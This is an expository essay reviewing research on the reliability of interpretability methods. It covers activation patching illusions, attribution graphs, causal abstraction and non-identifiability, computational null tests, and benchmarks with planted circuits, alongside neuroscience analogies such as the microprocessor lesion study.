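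After an ablation, the later parts of a network still compute with whatever they receive, including inputs they never get in normal running. The zebra finches' HVC gradually adjusted to losing Nif, but a frozen network doesn't adjust, so researchers can't find out by waiting whether the ablation did harm only by disrupting the parts downstream. Training the network further would be more like letting the birds recover, but it might also teach the network a new way to do the task.

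Choosing the replacement activation carefully reduces the disruption but doesn't eliminate it. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined on the words where it mattered most, zero ablation increased the final rescaling every time, and resample ablation still did so 91% of the time. Activations that are each normal may also form an abnormal combination. For example, after a patch, one head carries information from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, while the others carry information from one in which John does.

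### Patching through a dormant route

This problem is worse when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole part. They change how far the activations extend along that direction to match another run, and leave the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use.

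Their example is a tiny network that copies its input. It converts a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input affects the output only through h₃. The first activation is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

We now run the network on 1 and patch it by replacing its value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the value from a run on 5. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch changes both h₁ and h₂. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect for an input of 5, so we might conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

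Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched one layer's neurons for a direction that carries the position of the names, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching all the layer's neurons instead increased the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, patching the rest reduced the difference by 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction in the running vector between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers reduced the difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse its sign, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

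Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that h₃, the direction that really carries the signal in the tiny network, would also fail the removal test. Part of h₃ also has no effect on the output, and when they removed that part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5.

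This counterexample works only if the remaining direction is left shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge the original code does, the patch gives 5 again. But the dormant direction then passes the test too, because what remains of any direction in this network lies along the same line. So we can't use this tiny network to judge whether the test is reliable. The test is more informative in GPT-2, because the layer there has 768 outputs rather than one.

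Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with success rates of about 85% in their own work. They conclude that the search had found nothing relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to this preference, so a part that shifts it halfway matters even if that part cannot reverse it alone.

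The remaining disagreement is about what the patch is evidence for. It shows what the network would do in the patched state. But no input to the tiny network produces the activations (3, 2, 1), so the patch is misleading evidence about how the network normally copies its input. Makelov and colleagues think the same confusion may explain why researchers can edit a fact at a layer that does not seem to store it.

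### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues needed many separate experiments to explain how a model processes one kind of sentence. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a faster method in *Circuit Tracing*. They built a replacement model, in which they replaced the blocks of neurons with more interpretable components, and graphed how these components affect one another on a given prompt.

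The stand-in is a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from themselves, while a transcoder predicts what a block of neurons will output from what goes into it. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer n is

m̂ₙ = z₁d₁ₙ + z₂d₂ₙ + …

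where the sum covers the features that read at layer n or earlier, z is how active a feature is, and dₙ is the direction it writes at layer n. As with an autoencoder, training favours accurate predictions with few active features.

For each prompt, the researchers then freeze the attention weights and the divisors used in rescaling at their values in the original model. The blog summary *Paper of the Day* explains that this makes the effects of features on one another linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions. For instance, if a feature that promotes "Austin" has an input of 5, 3 might come from features for Texas, 1.5 from features for capitals and 0.5 from error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to predict. *circuit-tracer*, a free version of the tool on PyPI, computes these direct effects for every active feature, error node and input token.

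In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph, the researchers changed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, since a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin should not have produced California's capital.

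Many prompts gave less clear results. According to notes on the website Knowledge Atlas, only about 25% of graphs gave satisfying insight. The notes add that the graphs do not explain why a head attends where it does, because the attention weights are frozen. This gap is serious because, in the sentence about Mary and John, much of the computation steers the name movers' attention, and a graph would take the result as given. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partly reveal the steps a model took.

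Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that several other organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method. In 2026 Arora and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary neurons instead, which requires no replacement model.

Patrawala and colleagues' finding that layers reverse one another also bears on these graphs. A layer tended either to cancel each of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output almost completely or to strengthen it by about half. They suggest, but have not tested, that one layer writes several candidates and the next removes the wrong ones. For example, at the end of "1,808,202" a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might erase the first two. If they are right, a feature that is active at one layer may represent something the network is about to discard. A cross-layer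 transcoder could represent both steps, since its features can write to several layers, but an autoencoder trained on one layer could not.

It would also make interventions on features harder to interpret. Patrawala and colleagues point to earlier work in which steering a model required raising a feature to as much as ten times its highest normal activation, perhaps because later layers cancel smaller changes. So the graph may still be right if a modest change to a feature has no effect, and an effect that appears only after an extreme change may be weak evidence about the feature's normal role.

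### Which claims does the evidence support?

Joshi and colleagues use the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation (association, intervention and counterfactuals) to compare what a method can establish with what researchers claim. Their main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

- Association: if some activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from them. It does not follow that the model represents refusal there.
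- Intervention: if changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. They may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the refusal.
- Counterfactual: given one prompt that got past the refusal, we can ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that prompt and not automatically to others.

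The same comparison shows how claims about common methods can go too far.

| Method | What the evidence supports | Stronger claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The property is decodable | The network uses the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few directions at a time can rebuild the activations | These are the network's own concepts |
| Ablation or patching | Changing this part changes the output on the prompts tested | This part is the mechanism |
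| Steering (adding a direction to the activations) | The direction can control the behaviour | The network normally uses this direction to represent the concept |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too high on the causal ladder, typically because researchers had patched a part and then wrote that it "encodes" something or is "the circuit". A language model made the first classifications, and seven models working separately agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. The 53.5% figure also depends on treating "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean "is decodable from". Without the cases that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn that the result concerns wording and does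 not show that the findings are wrong.

They may also require too much for counterfactual claims. They argue that patching alone cannot support such claims, because we also need a model of what stays fixed when we imagine the change. That is clearly true of an animal, but we can rerun a frozen network on exactly the same input, with one activation changed and any randomness held fixed. As McGrath and colleagues point out, we already know the network's causal model, including every parameter. Patching therefore directly shows what this network would have output had this activation been different.

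The difficulty arises again when we ask about refusal or honesty rather than a particular activation. We have to decide which activations represent the concept, and a successful patch does not rule out that other choices would have worked equally well.

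## Can several incompatible explanations fit the same network?

Someone who says that a network adds two numbers before adding a third is claiming that a simple algorithm correctly describes what the network does. This is a stronger claim than saying that some activation affects the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a formal standard for such claims, meant to rule out plausible explanations that have no connection to what happens inside the network. But later results suggest that many rival explanations of the same network can meet this standard.

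### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. Here the detailed model is the network, the simpler one is an algorithm with a few variables, and a map τ translates states of the network into values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we get the same result in either order: intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then make the matching intervention on the algorithm. In symbols,

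τ(state of the network after intervention i) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(i)

where ω(i) is the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to i.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. We hypothesize that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and that a certain group of neurons carries S. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a definite prediction about the result.

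1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 9), and store the group's activations. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for S = 9.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), where S is 3 and the output is 6.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the group's activations with the stored ones.

If we make the same swap in the algorithm, S becomes 9 while c is still 3, so the network should output 12. Twelve is the wrong answer for both inputs, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. An output of 18 would instead suggest that the group carries the final total, and 15 would suggest that it carries b + c, since 1 + 14 = 15. If the output stayed at 6, the swap would have had no effect.

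One swap proves little, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match for 940 of 1,000 pairs, the IIA is 94%. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

A variable like S may lie along a direction rather than in particular neurons. Researchers can therefore transform the activations with a reversible map, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back. In distributed alignment search, a program adjusts a rotation until the swaps produce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible, and researchers then measure the IIA on new pairs. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

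### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, we can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
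- At every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable for most networks in use. They also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding.

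The adding network helps show why the theorem holds. Suppose the network really adds b and c first. Each input still produces its own distinct activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the source input as (4, 5, 9) and write 9 into a coordinate labelled S. Swapping this coordinate into the base run gives a combination that no ordinary input produces, with S = 9 next to the rest of the information about (1, 2, 3). The map can therefore translate it back into any activations we like, including some that make the network output 12, so the network passes the test even though the map did the adding.

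The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of trained map: selections of neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear. In their first task, a network receives two pairs of items and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With rotations, its IIA was much lower in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests looking for the two checks in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the checks might be. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

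In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it to use that one. If p, q and r are each true or false, "(p and q) or (q and r)" always gives the same result as "q and (p or r)", but the algorithms for the two expressions compute different intermediate values. They trained the network to use the first algorithm. With rotations, the IIA in the layer they had trained was essentially perfect for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. With non-linear maps, this difference almost vanished. The same thing happened when they trained a network to use the second algorithm.

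They also tested language models from the open Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The candidate algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the first or the second person named does the giving. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights, although these models cannot do the task. The two smallest models cannot do it even after training.

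Not every attempted match succeeded. In the task with two pairs, an algorithm that begins by copying the first item stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, a non-linear map fitted more than 99% of those examples, so the map probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set. In practice, the risk of a spurious match depends on how powerful the map is and how much it has to fit.

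### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many rival explanations without such powerful maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and then see whether either holds. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

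They tried the two main strategies in interpretability research. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that each neuron could represent. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

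The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

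Explanations at different levels need not conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify in the same way, yet give different algorithms or locations for the algorithm. Their counts still overstate the conflict somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But the finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly does not depend on how we count circuits.

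XOR may also be unusually easy to explain in several ways. Apart from some random noise, it has only four inputs, which form 16 pairs of base and source, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. They accept that large language models may differ from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

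Statisticians would call this a lack of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the kind of evidence we have can determine its value. If we know only that x + y = 10, the sum is identifiable but x is not, and measuring the sum more precisely won't help. We would need a different kind of measurement, such as x − y.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

A method can also produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the standard analysis of the time found places in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

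The error came from the number of tests. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 50,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms. The remedy, called correcting for multiple comparisons, is to require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

*The Dead Salmons* repeats the experiment on BERT with random weights. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many components of its activations for a correlation with whether the review was favourable. Without a correction for the number of tests, some of the correlations were statistically significant. A correction would remove those, but it would not help where an untrained network really carries information about the label, because a probe can learn from the activations which words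 go with a good review.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail.

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the settings or the random starting point, or comes from running too many tests. The salmon is an example.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when researchers allow only linear features and the network uses something else.
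- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network.
- Mismatch: researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. For example, they show that a property is decodable and report that the network computes it.

Larger samples reduce estimation error, but they do nothing about non-identifiability.

### Weak evidence and spare pathways

*The Dead Salmons* also separates two sources of non-identifiability. One is underspecification, in which the data are too limited to choose between the many models that fit them. This mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, which also find interpretable features in random networks. The other is overdetermination within the network, which mainly affects methods that intervene.

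The paper's example of overdetermination is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit that contains only A always gives the right output, and so does a circuit that contains only B. Choosing the smaller circuit does not settle which explanation is right, because the two are the same size and A and B play identical roles. Removing either part alone leaves the output unchanged, so in a brain with this arrangement, removing one area at a time would reveal nothing. But if we set A or B to a value of our choice, the three possible explanations (the output depends on A, on B, or on both) make different predictions.

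| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the network in every column. Researchers can therefore address overdetermination by testing a wider range of interventions, but to address underspecification they have to allow fewer kinds of explanation. In a large network it is harder to know which interventions to try, because a spare pathway may matter only on certain inputs.

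Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't fit this division neatly. Their method uses interventions, but more swaps would not expose a false match, because an unrestricted map can be complicated enough to pass all of them. The solution is to restrict the map.

### Comparing a result with a computational null

To guard against dead salmons, the same paper recommends running every analysis on computational nulls as well, such as copies of the same network with random weights. If B such networks go through the analysis and k of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

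p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even with 20 random networks, p can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, because its lowest possible value is 1/21.

The researchers tried this on three probes, with 100 nulls for each.

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of trained BERT did better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks.
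- For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the nulls.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, they used Pythia-160m and kept its trained token vectors in the null, randomising only the layers above. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. By the last random layer this had fallen to about 38%, and the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than that.

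Success at this probe is poor evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, because most of that success does not depend on BERT having learned anything. The results don't rule out that it has, however. The third null tests only whether the layers add anything to what the token vectors already contain. Researchers therefore need to report which null they used.

The paper also recommends stating uncertainty. Researchers often report an IIA as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of pairs. For instance, an IIA of 94% measured on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the search for a map gives different results from different random starting values, the margin should be wider.

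Neither safeguard is enough to choose between two explanations that beat the null by the same margin. The paper suggests that researchers should then report every explanation that fits, rather than just the one their method happened to find.

### Can we narrow the choice?

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, between a network and an algorithm. Rotations identified the right algorithm in the networks that Sutter and colleagues had trained to use it, and in the largest Pythia model their interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. These results seem to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may perform part of the task themselves. A rotation will also miss any variable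 that the network stores in a non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide case by case which maps to allow. Researchers already face this difficulty with probes, which may learn the task themselves if they are too powerful and miss information in the network if they are too weak.

A second response is to test the map on new kinds of input. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random network but worked perfectly on the trained one. This is good evidence that the earlier match with the random network depended on memorised names. But new inputs don't always expose a false match. In the task with two pairs of items, the score of over 80% for random networks came from inputs that weren't used to train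 the map.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations that pass every test. Many of the explanations they found were equally simple, and they see little reason to reject a quite different algorithm just because it uses one more neuron than its rival.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the easier problem of testing whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. They first make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure similarity by how closely a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants. The congruity score is 1 if a network is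 closer to its own variant only half the time, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variant.

The method was tested on six hand-written transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 variants of each. Four sort the list, and two count to detect duplicates. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

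On the task with Mary and John, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one instead. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva need to know which parts of the network lie outside the circuit. If a network has many circuits that work equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found, the congruity score may depend on which one they start from.

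### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

We could also accept a set of explanations when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Joshi and colleagues call such a set an equivalence class, and stress that its size depends on what we can do to the system. In their example, we can't tell a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one just by looking at them and weighing them, but we can with a magnet.

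For some purposes, any explanation in the class is adequate. Méloux and colleagues mention the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. But explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different results for the next intervention. In the network with two pathways, someone who believed that only A produced the output might remove A to stop it, and the output would continue. People who want to disable a harmful behaviour therefore have a practical reason to care which explanation is right.

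Philosophers of science call this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Two theories can disagree about what the world is like and still make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but predict the same motions.

The cases in this section are underdetermined in different ways. In the network with two pathways, the evidence is incomplete, and setting A and B directly completes it. With an unrestricted map, no further swap would help. We can already compute what the network would do after any change to its activations, but we haven't settled what should count as carrying out an algorithm.

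Philosophers of mind faced this question before interpretability researchers did. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that if we can pair physical states with computational states however we like, every ordinary object, even a rock, carries out every finite computation. Many critics replied that most such pairings don't count, because whoever draws them up must already know the computation's steps. The same objection applies to the map that added 4 and 5.

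This reply rules out the worst maps but does not tell us exactly which others to allow. *The Dead Salmons* points out that even someone who believes each network has one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. We can test a proposed restriction by trying it on networks whose algorithm was fixed in advance, as Sutter and colleagues did, and seeing whether it leads to the right one.

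## Do these methods work on systems we already understand?

Sutter and colleagues could check their maps because they had chosen the networks' algorithms. Biologists rarely have that advantage. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) followed a school mathematics teacher's advice to try an approach on a problem with a known solution. He chose a broken radio with about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

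Lazebnik imagines biologists who know only that a radio is a box that should play music. They buy many working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a long metal object, and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a graphite object that seems just as essential, and shows that the radio can play without the metal one. They argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs, so each finding is true only when the switch is in one position.

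Eventually the biologists have catalogued every component, every connection and the effect of removing each component. The catalogue helps them replace a burnt-out component. It probably doesn't help if several adjustable components are out of tune, because those components look the same and have the same connections as before. Lazebnik thinks an engineer could repair the radio because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for describing circuits.

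### A chip that engineers understand

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a test like the one Lazebnik imagined. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. For "behaviours", they used three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only the first ten seconds of each.

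Engineers know how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one number each. The unit that does this contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods would lead to this description.

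In the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. All three games still started after 1,565 of the lesions, and none started after 1,560. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors".

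Suppose, for example, that a transistor helps an adder carry a one from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry as it starts. Damaging the transistor stops only Donkey Kong, although the transistor does the same job in every program. By Woodward's definition it is a cause of the game's starting, and it is probably part of the mechanism too. But it would be wrong to conclude that it is specific to Donkey Kong, because a fourth game might need the same carry. The 1,565 lesions with no effect are also hard to interpret, because a lesion that forces a transistor on will make it seem unnecessary if it was already on when it mattered.

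The other methods gave results that looked much like results from brains:

- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections. One type stores digital states, two mostly invert signals, and another controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These roles are real, but nobody has a method for working out from such types what the whole circuit computes.
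- **Tuning curves.** Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared the spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they examined is directly involved in setting it, and the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.
- **Correlations.** Among 64 transistors, most pairs were nearly independent, yet large groups switched together in ways that independent transistors would not. Real neurons show the same pattern. The statistics did not reveal the simple interactions that produced it.
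- **Local activity.** The researchers averaged the switching within small regions, much as brain scans average the activity of many neurons. Different regions had different rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation.
- **Estimated connections.** Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. The researchers correctly inferred that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall they missed the effect in the other direction, and for Donkey Kong they found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently.
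- **Whole-chip recording.** They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable results. Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Knowing that these signals exist does not tell us what the chip does with the data.

### Was it a fair test?

Starting a video game requires many operations at once, so it is a poor way to isolate any of them. Jonas and Kording accept this, and say the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation or if they had controlled the code it was running. They add, correctly, that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that needs only one kind of computation. Comparing two behaviours can still help, as it did when Morris tested rats with hidden and visible platforms.

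Damaging larger parts may also give clearer results. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a thought experiment, a neuropsychologist studies computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly locates the display function by finding that those with display problems share damage to the video card. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions to a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they deny that knowing where something happens amounts to understanding it.

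Another objection is that a brain is not organised like a chip. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, come in hundreds of types and work much more in parallel. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that a program tends either to run or to crash, while damage to a brain often changes behaviour subtly. When Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae, some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, and one made them swim more often. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be cautious about generalising from chips to brains, and that single-cell tuning may be more informative in a brain if its areas are specialised. But they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains overall. Their reply is stronger for tuning curves and Granger causality, which rest on correlations in any system, than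 for lesions, whose results depend on how functions are divided among the system's parts.

Benster also thinks better experiments would succeed. We could vary the voltages on one transistor to learn what it does, then stimulate a handful to discover the logic gates, then move up to an adder. With the wiring diagram, we could eventually describe the whole chip. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They call their own use of the methods naive, and say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. So they tested only what standard analyses show without a good hypothesis to guide them. Benster admits that working upwards may be harder in a brain, because we don't know what its modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

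### Removing parts in combination

The lesion results might also have been misleading because Jonas and Kording made the lesions one at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined lesions in a small network that plays Space Invaders. The network has 12 inputs and six possible actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

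They measured each part's contribution with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Imagine adding the parts to an empty network in a random order and recording how much the score rises or falls as each one joins. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ(A) = average of [score with A and the parts before it − score with only the parts before it]

Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of two parts is present, and 0 otherwise. Whichever part is added first raises the score by 1, and the other adds 0. Averaged over the two orders, each part has a value of 0.5, even though removing either one alone would not change the score.

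In the Space Invaders network, removing neuron 0 had little effect, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Without that connection, the neuron may have sent harmful signals, which removing the whole neuron would have prevented. The Shapley analysis, based on 1,000 random orders, ranked neuron 0 as the most important.

Shapley values do not show how parts work together. If the score were 1 only when both parts were present, each would again have a value of 0.5, because whichever part was added second would raise the score by 1. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also analysed pairs, and found a few in which a second lesion restored performance that the first had damaged. Their network came from simulated evolution, so nobody knew beforehand how it worked, and the experiment did not test either method against a known answer.

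### Planting a circuit

Researchers can test a method on a network whose mechanism they know because they built it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network carries out the program by construction, but most of its weights and activations are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. A method could therefore succeed on this network and fail on any network that learned its task through training.

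Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make such networks more realistic. They trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary and John sentences. Training combined three requirements:

1. The network must give the right answers.
2. If the researchers swap an activation inside the circuit for one from another input, the output must change as it would in the program.
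3. If they swap an activation outside the circuit, the output must not change.

An earlier method lacked the third requirement, so parts outside the intended circuit could still contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out examples. The weights of these networks looked much more like those of an ordinary trained network than a compiled network's weights do. However, when the researchers set parts to zero instead of making swaps, some parts outside the circuit affected the output. This may mean that the planted circuits are incomplete, or only that zero is an unnatural value.

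They then tried several automatic methods for finding circuits. One, called ACDC, patches connections and discards those that make little difference. It did significantly better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of a network it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. But planting the circuits may have affected the result. The networks had unusually small gradients (the gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change), and subnetwork probing relies on gradients.

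### Does the best-scoring circuit match the planted one?

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the network's behaviour when they replace everything else in the network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, lets us compare this standard with a known answer. The methods rank a network's connections by importance. For a planted circuit, *MIB* scores each ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

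For GPT-2, whose true circuit nobody knows, they measured how far the proposed circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A score of 0 is best. The table gives both results for the Mary and John task.

| Method | Match to the planted circuit (AUROC) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
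| Estimating the effect of each patch from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, averaging gradients over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Comparing what parts write and read, without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |

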